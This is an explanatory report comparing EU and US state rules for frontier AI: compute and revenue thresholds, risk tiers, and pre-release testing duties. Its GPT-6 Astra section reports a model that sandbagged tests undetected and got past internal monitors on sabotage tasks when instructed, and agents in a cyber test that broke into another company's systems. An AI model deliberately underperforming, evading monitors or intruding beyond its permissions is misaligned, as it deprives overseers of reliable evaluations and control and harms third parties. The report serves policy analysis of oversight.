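A smaller frontier developer must tell the public what its model is for, but it does not have to explain how it checked for dangerous abilities. The statute's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer does not face it for failing to meet its reporting duties.

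New York's original RAISE Act based its threshold on a developer's spending rather than revenue, and set it at $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models. The 2026 amendments replaced this with California's revenue test, and Illinois uses the same revenue figure.

A new laboratory with $150 million in compute costs and no sales would have had full duties under New York's original text, but under the amended text it has only the lighter duties of a frontier developer. Low compute costs no longer exempt a profitable company from the full duties.

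Falling prices would also have weakened a cost test over time. On the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $112 million, just above New York's original threshold. At $1.50, the same computation costs $84 million, which is below the threshold. A fixed revenue threshold has a different drawback, since inflation and market growth gradually bring more companies above it.

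### The argument for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further than the state laws. They argue that the law should select large AI developers mainly by how much they spend, without first assessing any particular model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

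Part of the case for company-based laws is that models are hard to classify. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 trained to reason before answering, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Future models may keep learning while people use them, which would make it unclear when training ends. Developers also constantly adjust and combine models, so a law that requires a report for every "new model" has to define that term. Under a company-based law, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems.

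The larger part concerns risks that do not come from a single model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own models. A developer might run dozens of small models together, none of them above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines regulators, by contrast, can concentrate on the product because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

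Rules could instead select models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing body, develop a changing definition of frontier models based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This would track danger more closely than compute or money. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. This objection seems strong where the developer runs the tests itself, and weaker where a government body does.

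The state laws mix these approaches by testing both a model's compute and a company's revenue. Some of their duties, such as those on internal use, cover the company's conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider combining model tests with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step, although their example of a company test uses spending rather than revenue.

A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could exceed a $1 billion research spending threshold years before it reached $500 million in revenue. Research spending is a better sign of work at the frontier, but revenue is easier to verify because companies already report it in their accounts, and it better reflects whether a company can pay for compliance.

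### Objections to company-based tests

A company could try to avoid a threshold by splitting into several firms that each fall below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such schemes. Banking law, for example, treats firms under common control as one. They also expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. California's rule on affiliates similarly combines the revenue of firms under common control. It would probably not cover a laboratory that depends on a rich investor or cloud provider but is not controlled by it.

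A small company with a dangerous model is a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that abilities may spread until models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They argue that society would still need special rules for the leading developers, whose models would pose new risks. For everyone else, they admit that they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest separate rules if only a few smaller firms are involved, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

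Revenue also doesn't measure danger. Two companies could release identical models and have different duties because one of them also earns money from advertising. The best defense of the revenue test is that it is meant to spare companies that can't afford a compliance department. This is a reasonable argument for exempting them from paperwork, but a less convincing one for exempting them from risk assessment, since a company that can pay for more than 10^26 operations can presumably pay to test the resulting model.

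### Open-weight models at the point of entry

The EU partly exempts open-source models. Under Article 53, their providers need not prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source license that lets others use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A license that forbids commercial use does not qualify. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

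The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. Its provider then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model, regardless of the license or the company's size.

The three US state laws have no exemption for open weights. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open-weight release. The South Korean criteria that law firms have described, such as how much compute was used in training and whether the model is state of the art, do not depend on the license either. China's filing rules apply to services offered to the public, so they mainly affect whoever runs a chatbot on the model. The UK and US federal testing programs are voluntary for both open and closed models, and the US federal threshold is classified.

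If an independent company with $40 million in revenue releases a strong model under a free license, its duties depend on how much compute it used.

| Training compute | European Union | California, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 | Copyright policy and training summary only, unless the Commission designates the model | No duties |
| 4 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk: notification and full duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | No duties |
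| 1.2 × 10^26 | Same as for 4 × 10^25 | Basic facts about the model and incident reports, but no safety framework |

If the company's revenue were $600 million, only the bottom right cell would change. The EU treats the two larger models more strictly, which arguably fits the danger better because nobody can take back released weights. But a small company may struggle to meet duties that legislators wrote with much richer companies in mind.

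The smallest model, of which DeepSeek-V3 is a real example, is the most difficult case. No state law would cover such a model, and its treatment in the EU would depend on whether the Commission was willing to designate it. The reach criteria would help little, because people can download open weights from many sites and run them without registering with the developer. The Commission would have to rely mostly on benchmarks and other evidence of the model's abilities. Its research service has published an outside study of reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), but the Commission has not replaced the test based on registered users.

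Even the lightest EU duties have had limited effect on some developers of strong models. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a published training summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It noted reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was comparable to the larger American models. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

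## How risk tiers are defined by capability and harm

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of covered models decide how much risk is too much, but they must follow a prescribed method and justify their limits to the AI Office. The three American state laws define how much harm counts as a catastrophe and leave companies to decide which capabilities could cause one.

### Harm, probability and capability

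A risk threshold can take three forms. A harm threshold sets the size of loss that counts, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A probability threshold sets the maximum acceptable chance of a loss of that size in a given year. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided.

Older industries often combine the first two. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. Engineers can attempt such estimates because valves, pumps and pipes have long failure records. Frontier models have no comparable record, and none of the EU or state rules contains such a number.

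Some proposals measure risk by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), in its report on a meeting about risk tiers, suggests that tiers could classify systems by expected harm, with specific safeguards for each tier. For example, a 0.2% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is an expected loss of $2 million a year. Most people would regard this very differently from a guaranteed loss of $2 million a year, though the expected loss is the same, so a tier based only on expected harm can understate rare disasters.

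Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk thresholds but measure danger less directly. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities.

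Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 criminal groups a year attempt a cyberattack that would cause more than $1 billion in damage, and each has a 0.01% chance of success. The chance that one succeeds is about 20 × 0.01%, or 0.2% a year. If a model may add at most one percentage point to that risk, the total can rise to 1.2%, which allows each group a 0.06% chance. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the model makes a group six times as likely to succeed.

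If there are 200 such groups, the starting risk is 2% and the ceiling is 3%, so the model may make each group at most one and a half times as likely to succeed. Nobody knows exactly how many groups there are, or how a test score translates into success against a real target. This uncertainty is the main reason Koessler and colleagues would not yet base release decisions directly on risk estimates.

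### The EU's method

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, applies to companies that sign it and have a model with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks, as listed in the copy of the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much more destructive.
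- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They must also look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

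For each risk, the company describes scenarios in which harm could occur, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and traces how an ability could lead to harm. It must then estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* treats this as an improvement on common practice, in which companies compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself.

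The Code also allows the estimate to be given in words instead of numbers, either as a single term such as "moderate" or as a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Two companies could use the same words for quite different probabilities.

The company then compares its findings with the risk tiers it defined in its safety framework. For the four listed risks, the tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The framework also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when the company's models will reach the next one. For any other risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

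A company may not know exactly how close its model is to a tier, so the Code also requires a safety margin. Suppose a company's next cyber tier starts when a model completes 50% of a set of difficult attacks, and its new model completes 42%. Better tools might have raised the score by five points, and planned updates might add another five, bringing the model to 52%. The margin must allow for such errors and improvements, and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

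A signatory may develop, use or release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision, explains the safety margin, and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

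The provider therefore chooses how much risk to accept. The Code lets signatories update their frameworks, as long as they record how and why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A company could move a tier to fit a finished model, but it would have to tell the regulator. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that setting the tiers in advance prevents providers from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. This seems too strong, because the Code deters such changes but doesn't ban them.

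### "Catastrophic risk" in the state laws

California's SB 53 has a much narrower definition of the harm that matters. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

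- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

For a risk to count as catastrophic, the statute requires both one of these three kinds of conduct and harm that meets the casualty or damage figure. A model that evades its developer's control but could not plausibly contribute to harm on that scale poses no catastrophic risk under the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the figures alongside the kinds of conduct, as if any one item were enough.

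The definition leaves out some serious cases. If criminals closely direct a model during a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage, the attack may not count, because humans oversaw it. A thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would cause the same loss but probably not count as a "single incident". The law also excludes dangers from information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Large-scale manipulation, the fourth risk in the EU's list, counts only if it takes one of the forms above.

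New York and Illinois now use the same definition, but legislators in California and New York first considered a higher casualty figure.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, earlier draft of SB 53 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California, SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York, original RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
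| New York, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

The first row comes from a California State Assembly analysis, and the third from TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Lowering the figure to 50 brings more scenarios within the law but may have little effect on developers, because an estimate of what a model could do to a city is unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish 60 deaths from 110.

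None of the three laws sets a probability threshold. "Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched scenarios, but a developer could reasonably apply it to a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million. The laws don't set a capability threshold either. California requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so developers are not required to use more than one tier.

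New York's amending bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses almost the same wording as California's law but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two laws' framework requirements identical, but the words "in detail" could still help a regulator who thinks a framework is too vague. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill follows California's version.

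State law makes the company's own tiers partly binding. A large developer must comply with its framework, so releasing a model that the framework requires it to withhold would break the law. But the company can write a permissive framework, or change a strict one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the state laws separately prohibits releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable, whereas the EU Code does for its signatories.

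The Illinois audits will not fill this gap. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they check whether a company complies with its own standards. A developer with lax tiers could therefore pass every year.

### Cyber tiers at three companies

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This damage figure is at least a hundred times California's. A company could therefore rate a danger as less than severe under its own policy when it counts as catastrophic under the state's law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions on the most serious risks.

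The three best-known American developers also define dangerous cyber abilities differently. The table uses the framework versions in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code. OpenAI still applied its tiers in September 2026, but the other two companies may have changed their policies since those versions.

| Company and policy | Cyber tier | What reaching it triggers |
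|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High: removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |
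| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | One critical level: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Review of safeguards before release, and stronger protection of the weights |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | No formal tier; the policy lists cyber operations as an ability to investigate | No automatic safeguards |

OpenAI defines its Critical tier by particular feats, which testers can try to reproduce. Google DeepMind's level is closer to a risk estimate, since testers must judge how much extra harm a model's help would lead to. Google DeepMind's approach fits the purpose of the tier better but leaves more room for judgment.

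The same model could therefore be in the top tier at one company and in no cyber tier at another. The second company might still withhold it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although the company's 2025 policy had no cyber tier. But without a tier, outsiders cannot tell in advance what would lead the company to withhold a model.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

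A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the *Preparedness Framework* had a Critical tier before OpenAI had worked out how to respond to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's management decides.

OpenAI first had to use the Critical tier in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the definition.

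OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers.

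Experts then tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are directly relevant to the first part of the Critical definition, though that part refers to "many" critical systems and Astra's successes were against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's reading seems sensible, since waiting for successes against many more targets would delay the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute later concluded that its own tests supported the rating.

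The rating led OpenAI to add internal safeguards before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. It monitored all internal work in which Astra used tools, with a system that could alert people to stop a task. Before staff could use Astra, it also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. OpenAI paused work that did not meet these conditions.

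Some of OpenAI's caution came from a separate incident rather than the tier. The company had already paused some frontier training for two weeks because agents running a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28 after introducing new security requirements.

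For the public release on September 3, OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It trained the model to refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky, and added monitoring that can stop a task if the model appears to exceed its permissions. In tests with prompts designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model alone doesn't refuse every forbidden request, OpenAI also relies on separate filters and account checks.

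OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorized plans, but this safeguard looks weaker than it did for earlier models. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without detection, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that testers had asked for this behavior, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. The results still matter for the tier, because a safeguard that a model can evade should count for less in the decision to release it.

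OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its framework did not require an outside body to agree. If a model reached Critical, a signatory of the EU Code would also need to define a higher tier. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached for each of the four listed risks, and Critical is the highest tier in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was already rewriting the document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

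### Who should set the lines

The case for having regulators set risk thresholds rests mainly on legitimacy. A developer earns money from releasing a model, while much of the danger falls on people who never agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues, who advise companies to set the thresholds for now, consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that defining an "unacceptable" level of risk forces people to decide how much they will tolerate. When a company makes that decision privately, the public cannot take part.

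Competition is another reason. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The conditions include publicly acknowledging the change. Even so, one careless company could lower the standard for others. A common legal limit would make that much harder.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to show that usable limits are possible. Their *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes thresholds for some risks in eight categories, including cyberattacks, deception and economic disruption. They advise governments and companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because waiting for complete data could mean setting the limit after the harm has occurred. This argument is persuasive for weapons and large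 cyberattacks, where one late decision could do great harm. It is less persuasive for harms such as discrimination, which build up over many small cases and which society can often correct.

The main argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that they know more about their models. They see a model's abilities first and can change a test within days when it stops being useful, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. Legislators would probably need months or years, and by then every new model might pass the test written into the statute. A badly chosen threshold could also lead companies to focus on the listed ability and neglect others. Koessler and colleagues' own doubts about risk estimates support some caution about legal limits, since a limit of one in 10,000 means little if honest experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100.

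This argument is strong for capability lines but fairly weak for the other two. AI developers have no special expertise in deciding how many deaths count as a catastrophe or how small the chance of one should be. A regulator could set both limits and let companies propose the capability tests that would keep their models within them. The states have set a harm line but not an acceptable probability of crossing it.

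Such a system would also need officials who can tell whether a company's proposal is sound or just convenient for the company. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led work on its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and a review of the chapter about every two years. California's law doesn't assign any agency to approve a company's tiers.

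## Tests that developers must run before release in the EU and US states

The EU requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, and its Code of Practice describes in some detail what good testing involves. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and what they found, but let them choose the tests.

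### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

Article 55 does not name a particular test, set a pass mark or give a deadline. The timing comes from Recital 114, which in the European Commission's published text calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. The provider's own staff or outsiders may run them. A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty itself, so a provider could argue that it may test after release. That argument looks weak because Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce the risks of placing the model on the market, which they can hardly do properly afterwards.

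Under the Act, European standards are eventually meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Until one exists, providers may rely on the Code of Practice, which gives weaker protection because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Testing under the Code of Practice

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, requires signatories to run quick checks, such as automated benchmarks, throughout development and to complete a full assessment before release. Signatories choose in advance what triggers the quick checks, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or giving more people access. They must also settle their safety framework at least two weeks before release.

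The full assessment must use state-of-the-art methods. The Code gives examples, such as benchmarks, practical tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, but doesn't require a particular set. In a human uplift study, testers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Researchers can also study a flaw such as deceptiveness by deliberately training models to have it; these models are called "model organisms". Where the real questions are classified, as with nuclear weapons, a company can test on substitutes. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions will miss abilities that nobody anticipated.

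Whatever the method, the results must be accurate within the test, hold outside it, and be reproducible by others. This means using enough samples, keeping the test answers out of the training data, rerunning tests under different conditions, and reading records of what the model did.

The most demanding requirement is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. Signatories must put at least as much effort into elicitation as the attackers they are worried about would, and must give the model tools like those it will have in real products.

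If a model completes a certain cyberattack in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 41% for five attempts and 88% for 20. A criminal who can keep trying is therefore much more likely to succeed than a tester who tries once.

Testers must also minimize the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and this is getting harder. When OpenAI's testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected, so a low score alone is no longer good evidence that a model lacks an ability.

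Signatories must also test their safeguards, including against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them) and further training meant to remove them. The more the release decision relies on the safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. For example, a company must try thoroughly to break its model's refusals to discuss weapons if they are the only reason it considers the model acceptable, but the refusals matter less if the model has no useful information about weapons to give. An open-weight release makes the test much harder to pass, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

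### Staff, time and computing power for testers

Unlike the Act, the Code addresses the problem of companies running good tests with too few people and too little time. Under the Code, testing teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the danger in question. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate, having designed a widely used evaluation method, and three years of relevant work.

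The testers must also have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. The testers also need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and engineers who can find software bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is.

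The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough testing time for most risks and methods. A company could therefore defend a shorter period, but this is the closest the testing rules come to a fixed number. Four working weeks is long in an industry where companies sometimes release models a month or two apart. A company that keeps training the model during those weeks must also judge whether the early results still apply to the version it releases.

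The Code is also meant to separate the people who assess risk from those who want to launch the model. Developers can do this, for example, by putting risk assessment under an executive who is not also responsible for research or products. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, with some exceptions, including the shortcut below.

### The shortcut for similarly safe models

Companies often release a smaller or cheaper version of a model they have already assessed. The Code reduces their duties if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a given risk. Three conditions apply:

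- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that add no material risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The company must also know the reference model well. It can always use its own models, but it can use a competitor's only if it has the weights and everything else it would need to do the full assessment itself.

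The shortcut mainly lets the company skip using outside evaluators, regularly updating its report for the AI Office, and publishing summaries. The company must still report to the AI Office before release and explain why the new model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

This arrangement is weakest in how it treats older models. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This was a sensible way to start, since no model had completed the process by then. The weakness matters less every month, because few companies still release models weaker than the best of mid-2025.

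### The report to the AI Office

In the "Model Report", a signatory justifies its release decision to the AI Office. The signatory must also include every evaluation result relevant to the risks and explain how the testers ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's abilities. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and describe the limits of its safeguards and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

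The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can look at the model's behavior as well as its scores. If a model recognized that it was being tested in 2% of the samples, a random five would include such a case only about 10% of the time, while a random 150 would include one about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a decision is close.

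Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time they release the model. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it first sends an interim version that justifies the release. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before any official sees the complete test results.

The Code does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, even when they submit their report on time. If officials find a serious flaw in the testing, they will usually find it after launch. This is tolerable for a closed model, but if the weights are open, it could be too late to help.

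Companies must send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is about to replace it. If a deliberate change to a model would undermine the original justification, the company must complete a new assessment before the change reaches users. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. California's law is stricter on this one point because it always requires large developers to publish a summary.

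### Providers outside the Code

A provider that does not sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55. It must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Act does not define. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code. They also warn that providers outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

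The Code is therefore likely to become a standard for judging even the companies that rejected it. CSET called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. A provider that gave its testers five days would break no explicit rule, but it would have to explain why its results were as reliable as those from a month of testing.

### What the state laws make developers publish

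The state laws rely on two documents. The safety framework describes the company's general approach for all its frontier models, and each transparency report covers one model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover ten subjects. The subjects closest to testing are how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards based on the results, reviews the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model, and uses outside assessors. The others include security for unreleased weights, incident response and risks from internal use. The company must also explain how it takes account of national and international standards, but it does not have to adopt any.

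Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The basic version contains little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a model.

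A substantially modified model needs a new report. The developer's own framework sets out how to decide whether a modification is substantial, so a company that releases frequent small updates has some freedom to avoid new disclosures.

The New York and Illinois requirements are nearly the same. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill adds that the summaries must be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the framework duty starts later than most of the Illinois act. At first, then, companies must summarize assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, and they will presumably use the one they wrote for California.

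All three laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous. But the California and New York laws do not require companies to send the unredacted documents to a regulator, so normally nobody outside the company checks whether a redaction was justified.

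### Where the duty to test stops

The three state laws only indirectly require developers to test their models, through their frameworks. A framework must consist of documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so one that contains no assessment would not comply. The developer must then follow its framework and summarize any assessments it carries out under it.

However, an assessment does not have to be a test. A developer could promise that three senior employees will discuss each model's likely dangers before release. If they held the discussion and the developer summarized it accurately, the developer would probably comply with California's law. A developer that promised a month of red-teaming and did only a week would violate it. The law therefore penalizes broken promises more reliably than low standards, so a cautious company lawyer might advise promising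 less.

New York's version is slightly harder to satisfy in this way because it demands detail. The New York State Senate's amending bill also authorizes the state's new AI office to make rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements, including having companies send it their frameworks. It might use this power to demand fuller accounts of testing, although the wording suggests that the power covers disclosure and not the tests themselves.

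The state laws also do not bar a company from releasing a model it has found too dangerous, unless the company's own framework does. New York's original act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment repealed the article containing that ban and replaced it with disclosure duties close to California's.

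New York and Illinois do impose one real bar on developers. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the administrative costs. The statement works like a business registration, since it covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but nothing about the model's safety.

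| Rules | Duty to test | Method specified | Who receives the results | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | "State of the art", but no named test | The Commission, when it assesses compliance | Testing before release, according to Recital 114 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for each systemic risk | Standards for elicitation, staff, time and access, but no named test | The AI Office; the public in summary where necessary | Testing before release; full report by release or up to 15 business days later |
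| California | Indirect: the developer must follow its own framework | No | The public, in summary | Before or at release |
| New York (from January 2027) | Same as California | No, but the framework must be detailed | The public, in summary | Before or at release |
| Illinois (reports from January 2027, frameworks from 2028) | Same as California once the framework duty begins | No | The public, in machine-readable summary | Before or at release |

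### Who has signed, and what they publish

Most of the leading Western developers signed the whole Code. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes the Commission's list of signatories as of April 2026, which includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Amazon and Anthropic have also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

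A company's signature on the Code shows little about the quality of its tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is the most systematic public comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for one recent model each with the Code's requirements. It found, for example, that Anthropic had varied the computing power available during cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had reported results over five attempts for some biology tasks. The Code asks for measures of this kind.

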